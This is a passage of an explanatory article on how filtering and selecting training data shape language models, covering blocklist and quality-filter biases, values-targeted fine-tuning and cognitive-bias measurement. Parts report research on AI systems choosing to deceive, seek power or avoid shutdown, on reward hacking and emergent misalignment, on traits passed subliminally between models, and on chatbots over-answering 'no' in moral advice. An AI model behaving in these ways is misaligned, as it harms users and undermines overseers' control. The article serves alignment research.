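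Dodge and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they tested, words for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample they read, 22 per cent of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the excluded documents were about same-sex marriage or dating.

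The blocklist is also biased against long documents, because a single listed word is enough to remove a document and a long one has more chances to include one. If listed words appeared at random once in every 10,000 words, a page of 400 words would have a 4 per cent chance of removal and an essay of 4,000 words a 33 per cent chance. The sizes of the two versions of C4 fit this pattern. The blocklist removed 30 million documents containing about 42 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or roughly 1,400 each, while the documents it kept average about 430.

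The blocklist partly did what its users wanted. Deas and colleagues found that, among texts classed as African American English, those the blocklist kept were less often inappropriate or stereotyped than those it removed. Even so, their raters judged 28.9 per cent of the kept texts inappropriate for a language model to produce. Many of these contained a listed word in a variant spelling or with asterisks in place of letters. But the raters barely agreed about what was inappropriate, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

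### When quality is a proxy

A quality classifier scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection, a proxy for good writing, and does not look for harm. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested which writing this favours. They rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from its published description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

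Subject matter had a large effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. An article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

The researchers also compared the average scores of 968 schools. Scores were higher for larger schools and in places that were more urban, better educated or had more expensive houses. Each effect was modest on its own. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point, as was an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools. OpenAI presumably did not intend to favour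 student journalists from areas with expensive houses.

The filter was no better at identifying the qualities a developer might want. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The filter also tended to give low scores to Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays. For essays from an English examination, the question the candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did, and the filter scored essays about advertising particularly high.

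These scores do not measure how much text a developer would remove. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring this by applying filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as a document's length, repetition and use of symbols. The rules removed 42 per cent of pages from jewellery designers' sites but 16 per cent from counsellors' sites. They removed 47 per cent of pages from women's fashion sites and 19 per cent from law sites.

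Regions differed much less, from 26 per cent for northern Europe to 31 per cent for eastern Asia. Some of the fashion and shopping pages the researchers read consisted of product names and specifications, and had probably relied on pictures. Removing the leftover text from such a page may be reasonable, but it still makes the corpus wordier and less commercial, and leaves out some kinds of work more than others.

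A quality filter may keep racist writing that is grammatical and well punctuated, and it can even raise the proportion of harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two quality classifiers and measured how much of the material flagged by toxicity filters each one kept. The classifier based on pages popular on Reddit kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69.3 per cent of the flagged ones, which raises the flagged sentences' share of the text by a factor of 0.693/0.55, or 1.26. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences and more than 90 per cent of the flagged ones.

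### Text by a group and text about it

A filter can remove text written by members of a group, such as a Black engineer's post about bridges, or text that mentions them, such as a racist's post about Black people. Some text falls into both categories. Losing text by a group may leave a model less able to understand how its members write, while losing text about the group may remove insults, useful information or both.

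Dodge and colleagues measured both dialect and mentions of identities. Even when a text is correctly labelled as a dialect, its author may not be a native speaker. In the study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with features of African American English were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included companies' social media posts that imitated the dialect. A filter that removed the imitations would reduce the amount of text counted as African American English, but more of what remained would be authentic.

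Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts classed as African American English and White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. The filters included tools for identifying English, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and scores from language models. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which would make those texts more likely to be removed.

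This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond word lists, though it has weaknesses. The experiment measured average scores, but the number of texts removed also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The African American texts were about a third shorter on average, and greater length alone raised scores in Gururangan and colleagues' study. The experiment also used only texts that the dialect model classified with at least 80 per cent confidence. In C4, the native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts.

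The filters' scores also varied by genre. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations between speakers of African American English higher than tweets and hip-hop lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so even a fair filter could not have selected many. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

The distinction between authors and subjects is clearest in Stranisci and Hardmeier's main experiment, which examined only text about people. They found about 128,000 mentions of named individuals in each of five samples of Common Crawl and looked up each person's sex and origin. They then counted the mentions in sentences that each filter would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including African Americans.

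| Percentage of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The blocklist removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, but their share of all mentions fell only from 17.3 to 17.0 per cent because the list kept more than 95 per cent of the mentions of every group. The quality classifier based on Reddit pages had a smaller ratio between its removal rates for men and women, but it changed Western women's share much more, raising it from 17.3 to 20.0 per cent. Comparing removal rates can therefore exaggerate a small change or understate a large one, so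 it is better to compare retention rates.

Some of the difference between men and women was intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters and word lists removed. However, the blocklist probably had a larger effect in C4 than in the experiment, because the experiment removed single sentences and C4's makers removed whole documents.

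The choice of filter can affect which harms are removed as well as how many. The blocklist mostly matched sexual words, while a second list, aimed at hate speech, most often matched terms such as "slave" and "blacks", and even "married to". Two toxicity classifiers also disagreed, with the profanity classifier flagging only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that the other flagged.

### What the annotators would have kept

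In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Two were word lists, including the one from C4, and two were classifiers. Two annotators read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove them, considering the harm of both removing and keeping them. The annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged.

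The flagged sentences included a comment on how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang frankly about sex, and a description of how doctors examine a wart. One annotator pointed out that removing the sentence about warts would deprive people who have them of useful information.

The 88.5 per cent does not estimate how often filters are wrong across the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than average. Both annotators were linguistics undergraduates working as interns, and they disagreed on 15 per cent of the sentences. Their task also differed from that of the filters, since a list of sexual words works as intended when it flags a sentence about sex, and a reader who would keep the sentence may just have different values. The figure matches the one in the invented example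 with rare harm by coincidence, but the two may have partly the same explanation.

The audit's results for particular groups are even easier to misread. The C4 list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people, against 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people (people whose gender matches their sex recorded at birth). It flagged 61.4 per cent of sentences mentioning women, 47.3 per cent of those mentioning men and 99.3 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans.

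Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The result for Central Americans therefore shows that when any filter flagged a sentence about them, the C4 list of sexual words almost always did. It does not show that the list would remove nearly everything about them. If a corpus contains 10,000 sentences about a group, the filters flag 100 of them, and the C4 list flags 99 of those, the list's rate is 99 per cent, but it would remove less than 1 per cent of the sentences about the group. Measuring how much text the group loses would require including the sentences that no filter flagged.

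The same method can make one filter appear to treat a group well because another filter flags that group so often. The list of hate terms flagged 3.5 per cent of the transgender sentences and 5.7 per cent of the cisgender ones. If sexual vocabulary adds many transgender sentences to the flagged set, the hate list's percentage will fall even if it flags just as many as before.

### When a side effect is an acceptable price

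There is a good case for filtering, because the unfiltered web contains plenty that nobody wants a chatbot to repeat to a child or a customer. Stranisci and colleagues cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models produce less unsafe output but perform somewhat worse on standard tests. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that filtering made the models in the same study worse at recognising toxic text. These drawbacks are separate from the question of which groups lose text.

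Before deciding whether to accept a side effect, a developer should find out whether it can be avoided. In the invented example, the following choices all start with the same 10,000 documents.

| Choice | Harmful share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The original filter | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| The original filter, applied only to A | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| The original filter, with B's surviving documents given a weight of 1.26 | 1.2% | 10.0% |
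| A filter that removes 5% of harmless text from both groups | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| The original filter, with a perfect human review of B's removed documents | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The filter with equal error rates removes as much harmful text without reducing B's share. If a developer could build it at reasonable cost, losing B's text under the original filter would bring no benefit. Exempting B entirely is a poor alternative because it nearly doubles the share of harmful text.

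Giving more weight to B's surviving documents costs little and restores the group's share of the data, but it doesn't bring back what the filter removed. If the filter removed most of B's writing about sexual health, the developer would mostly be giving more weight to B's writing about other subjects. Weighting also requires knowing which documents belong to B, which can be difficult, as the trouble with the dialect labels shows.

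Companies may be able to afford human review of the documents a filter removes. By Deas and colleagues' count, the C4 blocklist removed about 166,000 documents classed as African American English. At one minute per document, reading them all would take nearly 2,800 hours. At the $22.50 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid their raters, this would cost about $62,000, which is little for a company training a large model. Long documents would take more than a minute, and reviewers would bring their own attitudes to dialect and offence. Even so, expense is a weak reason to review none of the removed documents.

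Sometimes no affordable method removes the harm without the side effect, and the developer has to weigh one against the other. The decision depends partly on the kind of harm. Losing 225 harmless documents from group B might be justified if the filter also removes 90 sets of instructions for making a weapon, but would be harder to justify if it removes 90 documents that swear. The decision also depends on what the lost documents contain. Losing most of what B has written about its own history is worse than losing the same number of product listings.

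A filter may remove text written by the same people it protects. Members of B might gladly give up some of their own writing if the filter also removed abuse aimed at them, or they might want the abuse kept because they think a model that has seen it will be better at recognising it. Retention rates cannot show which they would prefer.

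## What models learn from data chosen for a value

Developers filter training data to change how a model behaves, but the filter directly changes only the data. The model may learn the chosen value, fail to apply it in new situations, or learn something else from the same examples.

### Eighty answers written to match a set of values

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), then at OpenAI, ran an early, direct test of the idea in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They drew on US and international human rights law to write positions on eight categories of sensitive topics. For example, their position on human characteristics was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

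The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with the positions. Seventy were about broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten covered categories in which the model had done badly, and included "What makes a person beautiful?" Writing new answers, like selecting existing text, relies on a small set of examples to teach a value.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. Three raters, who didn't know which model had produced each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the positions. Perspective API scored the same answers for toxicity.

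Training on the 80 answers improved both the ratings and the toxicity scores, and the ratings improved more in larger models. The control models' toxicity scores were between those of the original models and the models trained on the 80 answers. On most tests of general ability, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the original's.

The control passages were extracts, some of which probably started or ended mid-sentence, while the chosen data and the test both used questions and answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice in giving complete, measured answers. A better control would pair the same questions with equally polished answers that take different positions.

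The raters also measured agreement with the positions, so their scores cannot show that the positions were right. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) makes the related point that the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators involved in this work all need attention.

The side effects appeared in a separate test, in which Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "People would describe her as" 800 times and looked at the most common descriptive words. For women, the original models' top words included "mom", "breasts" and a slur. The new models produced "independent", but also "tomboy", which the researchers describe as a new bias towards masculinity. For Jewish people, the words changed from derogatory ones to "intelligence", a kinder stereotype. The largest model's top word for Muslims changed from "brotherhood" to "heterosexual",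 while some smaller models still produced words about terrorism.

The most common word is weak evidence of how a model portrays a whole group, but counting words showed changes that the average ratings did not.

### Choosing the pretraining data

Some researchers try to teach values before fine-tuning begins. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites earlier work by Korbak and colleagues (2023), who used human preferences during pretraining and lowered toxicity more than fine-tuning did, though only in models of about 100 million parameters. In the 2026 experiments, introducing safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through helped in ordinary use.

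One approach is to remove unsafe text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that uses the higher of two classifiers' harm scores. This catches more unsafe text, but it also wrongly flags more harmless text. If each classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless documents, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would flag 9.75 per cent. Developers still use such filters alongside other training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered harmful content from the pretraining data and later trained a separate safety model, whose behaviour they merged into the final model.

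Safe data do not guarantee safe behaviour. For instance, a model could combine harmless facts about two medicines into dangerous advice. In experiments reported in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), filtering and rewriting the data did not stop a model from acting on unsafe behaviour it had generalised from safe text, but adding written reflections on safety to the pretraining data did.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing bad examples with adding good ones, focusing on writing about AI itself, such as news reports, research papers and science fiction. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might predict that an AI assistant behaves treacherously, and then behave that way when told it is one.

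Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. The first used ordinary web text. The second used the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which cut about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus invented documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the data, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

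The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether what the models learned carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

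| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained hardly any AI systems in such situations. The two strategies also differed in the amount of text and the kinds of documents they used, so the comparison does not show that adding examples always works better than filtering.

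A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 per cent figure for ordinary text may partly reflect indifference or confusion. The fall to 6 per cent on the questions without matching documents is harder to explain by either.

The difference persisted after all four models received the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

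Training on good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the researchers added the documents. For the model that received the documents throughout training, scores fell by 11 points on both a test of physical common sense and a test of easy science questions. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so chance may account for some of these losses.

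The tests also contain a value judgement. One question asks an AI system whether it should make its successor follow an official specification or preserve the system's own values, and the answer counted as "aligned" is to follow the specification. Most people would probably agree, but that answer gives authority to whoever writes the specification. Tice and colleagues leave open which values a model should have.

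### When later examples conflict with the chosen value

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well this kind of early training holds up. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run in a fictional world. One set of midtraining documents taught a model to follow a charter of seven rules, and another taught it to maximise profit.

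The researchers then fine-tuned a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But after they replaced 164 examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The opposite substitution lowered the profit-trained model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent.

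The 164 replacements were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the two motives, since the other 98 per cent fitted both. The experiment therefore does not show that a few bad examples can undo almost any amount of good training. Similarly, if a model learns from driving recordings in which careful and timid drivers behave identically on most roads, a few clips from busy junctions could determine which kind of driver it imitates.

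This also helps explain why the effect lasted in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their fine-tuning data dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, and was not designed to contradict what the model had learned about how AI systems should behave.

In conversation, the model trained with 2 per cent conflicting examples still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them. Asking a model about its values may therefore be a poor test of how it will act.

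Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's rules, while only the midtraining documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model never trained on the charter. For Google's Gemma 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The documents helped, but not enough for a developer to rely on a model to follow a rule without training it on examples of that rule.

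### A score for cognitive bias

Training can also make a model worse at reasoning in ways that a test of its values would miss. Researchers measure this by giving the model two versions of a question, one neutral and one with an irrelevant influence. A cognitive-bias score is the normalised difference between the answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such tests, covering 30 biases, and used them on 20 models. In simplified form, their score is:

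score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral question and a₂ is the answer to the question with the irrelevant influence. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the model shows the bias expected in people. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a score of zero means the influence made no difference.

In one test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The neutral version simply asks for the share. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. Suppose the model answers 50 per cent to the neutral question and 70 per cent after the mention of 74. A higher answer is the expected bias here, so k is −1:

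score = −1 × (50 − 70) / 70 = 0.29

If the model answered 50 per cent both times, the score would be zero. If it answered 40 per cent after the mention of 74, the score would be −0.20, a shift in the opposite direction. One pair of answers is weak evidence, so researchers average the score over many scenarios.

A score near zero does not always mean good reasoning, since a model that answers 50 per cent to everything would score zero on every such test. Small changes of format can also alter the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

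The score also depends on what counts as irrelevant, as it does in tests of human raters. For example, a colleague who asks whether you will use more than 74 per cent may be hinting at what is normal, which would make the number relevant. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often help, so a developer must decide which ones a model should keep before trying to remove them.

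### Swapping the fine-tuning data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used these scores to investigate where a model's cognitive biases come from. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, which pair requests with suitable answers. Tulu-2 is a collection of conversations, and Flan covers more than 1,000 kinds of language task. Developers had previously fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan.

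They first fine-tuned each model on its usual dataset three times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls random parts of training such as the order of the examples. This showed how much the scores varied by chance. They then swapped the datasets, fine-tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, with three seeds each. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. Thirty of the tests came from Malberg and colleagues.

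If the instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias scores. If the biases were already in the pretrained model, fine-tuning it on the other dataset should change its scores little. The table shows scores for four of the biases, averaged over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
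| Framing effect (changing a choice because of how the question describes it) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias for valid arguments (judging logic by whether the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking facts that cannot affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

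The framing effect depends almost entirely on the pretrained model. It averages 0.375 higher in the OLMo models than in the T5 models, while the choice of dataset makes a difference of only 0.035. Belief bias follows the same pattern. Loss aversion depends mostly on the dataset, which makes a difference of 0.235, compared with 0.025 for the pretrained model. Information bias is high only when T5 is trained on Flan.

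To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then grouped the points in different ways and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, works like this for each model:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near zero means they overlap. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave an average score of 0.104. Grouping them by instruction dataset gave 0.028, barely better than the 0.014 from random groups.

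Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their evidence supports ranking pretraining first, but a score of 0.104 is low. On average, models that shared a pretrained model were only 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, and models that shared a dataset were 4 per cent closer.

Chance also had a large effect on some biases. The three versions of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group. The three versions of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for favouring the status quo. A researcher who trained only one version of each model could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

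The design does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data either. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, training method and architecture (the internal structure that turns an input into an output), and any of these could have produced the different scores. The researchers acknowledge the difference in architecture and partly address it with a second comparison. They analysed six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two models of similar size and design, that other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another dataset. These versions also grouped better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning dataset.

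The main experiment may also have made fine-tuning look weaker than it is. To save money, the researchers trained a relatively small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The six Llama 2 and Mistral versions had received full fine-tuning, so the cheaper training cannot account for the whole result.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain one architecture on two different corpora, then fine-tune both models the same way. Tice and colleagues did this for AI conduct and showed that changing only the pretraining data can change a model's choices. The same may not hold for anchoring or the framing effect.

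### Evidence that points to fine-tuning

Two other studies seem to contradict this conclusion. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning usually introduced or strengthened cognitive biases.

One test was for the certainty effect. A model chooses between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. In the neutral version, it chooses between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Both probabilities are a quarter of those in the first version, so on the standard theory of rational choice a person who prefers the chance of $4,000 in one version should prefer it in the other. People often choose the chance of $4,000 in the neutral version but switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

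In this study, the score was the share of answers that chose the expected option in the version with the influence, minus the share that chose it in the neutral version. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 for the certainty effect, and two later fine-tuned versions scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with fine-tuning. T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but that difference was not statistically significant.

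*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Dolan (2025) describes the study's four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation to 285 people in the United States and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the human participants did, even when acting would have helped more people.

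The models also tended to answer "no", which can produce contradictory advice. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report an employer's misconduct and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. The human participants did not show this pattern. Later experiments found both biases again with reworded dilemmas and with everyday problems from Reddit.

The tendency to say "no" is an error on any moral view, because it makes the advice depend on how the question is worded. Omission bias is less clearly an error, because some people sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that consistently followed this principle would reflect a value they hold.

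In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The Centaur result suggests that fine-tuning does not always cause these biases and that the choice of data or method matters. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from trying to make the model behave as a company and its users think a good chatbot should. Errors by raters might be part of the cause, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the rest of chatbot training.

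### Whether the results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. *Instructed to Bias* and the Llama experiment compare models before and after fine-tuning. The swap compares fine-tuned models with each other to find what explains their differences. Fine-tuning could bring out a bias in every model while the pretrained model determines the size or direction of that bias.

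The scores for belief bias with valid arguments fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. After fine-tuning on either dataset in the swap, OLMo's average was about −0.2 and T5's was about 0.1. Fine-tuning moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, and the choice of dataset hardly mattered.

The pretrained models may also have scored low because they did not understand the task. In the tests that offered a decoy product, the original GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever the options were. It was hardly responding to the content, so it could not show much human-like bias. When the researchers gave the pretrained Mistral a few examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about as high as the fine-tuned version's. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this does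 not explain every low score.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers further, preliminary evidence that bias can exist before fine-tuning. Models without any fine-tuning or human feedback sometimes showed a tendency to choose options that had paid well compared with their earlier alternatives, even when another option paid more.

A real conflict may remain over omission bias, which was not among the 32 biases in the swap. The Llama experiment used one family of models, so it does not show whether the same chatbot training would affect another pretrained model in the same way. Swapping the two chatbots' training data and repeating the moral dilemmas would answer that question. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the biases may be quite different in size in current systems.

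Developers who select data should measure biases before and after each stage of training, with several random seeds where possible. Replacing a fine-tuning dataset might remove a model's loss aversion but leave the framing effect almost unchanged.

### Truthful data and political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that selecting data for truthfulness can also give a model a political bias, even though truthfulness seems a safe choice because people of different politics can agree on it.

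They trained reward models, also called preference models, which score answers during fine-tuning. They used four datasets of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts about people and places, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset and repeated the training five times for each of the 12 combinations.

They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic, similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

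Explicitly political content in the training data is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers removed the political content they found before training the models. They searched by keyword and with a language model, and found it in about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others.

Writing style could also explain the political tilt. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model might give lower scores to statements containing that word without learning anything about truth. The researchers tested this by training a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar tilt on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, so style may explain the tilt there. On the other three datasets, its results did not match those of the larger models.

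The researchers do not settle on a cause. The models may have already learned from their pretraining text to associate certain political positions with factual or scientific writing, and the truthfulness data may have strengthened that association. Testing this would require giving the same truthfulness training to models with different pretraining data.

The tilt also varied by topic, and on some topics it reversed. Right-leaning statements about labour unions scored 0.23 lower than left-leaning ones, but right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation. Each figure adds the estimated effect of a statement's political side to the estimated change in that effect for the topic.

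Whether the tilt is an error depends on the statements. If a left-leaning statement about the climate agrees with the scientific evidence and its right-leaning partner does not, a truthful model should score the first higher. A preference for one side on labour unions is harder to justify as truthfulness when the statements are about how much power workers should have. Separating factual claims from value claims in the political pairs would show how much of the tilt is unintended.

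The results also call for caution because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have written one side more persuasively, despite the researchers' checks. Fulay and colleagues tested no reward model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the tilt carried over to a chatbot trained with one of the reward models they tested. Still, a developer who used one of these models to select truthful text could favour some political positions without intending to.

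### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not warn the user. As a side effect, the models sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to people when answering questions unrelated to programming.

In a control dataset, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Training on those examples did not have the same broad effect, so the flawed code alone could not explain that effect, and the apparent intention behind the answer mattered. A filter that judged only the code would have treated both datasets alike.

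One explanation is that models learn from pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character. Secretly harmful code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it makes the malicious character more likely in other contexts too. Flawed code supplied for a lesson is consistent with a helpful character, so training on it should not have the same effect.

Later work supports part of this explanation in more realistic conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it had to take actions. When the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the association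 between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared.

General examples of good behaviour may not give the same protection. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. The documents in the Anthropic experiments dealt with the specific association causing the problem, which may explain the different results.

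In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it generate number sequences. They removed any sequences that broke the required format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, while students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference did not.

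The effect depended mainly on the teacher and student starting from the same model. This suggests that the numbers carried no message about owls that any reader could decode. The proposed mechanism is instead a matter of shared parameters. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs. If the student starts where the teacher started and training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, the first small step is approximately:

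step = ηJᵀJd

Here η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the step with d:

d · step = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so a small step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, does not move the student's parameters away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves them towards it. The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point and does not guarantee that a student will show the trait in its answers.

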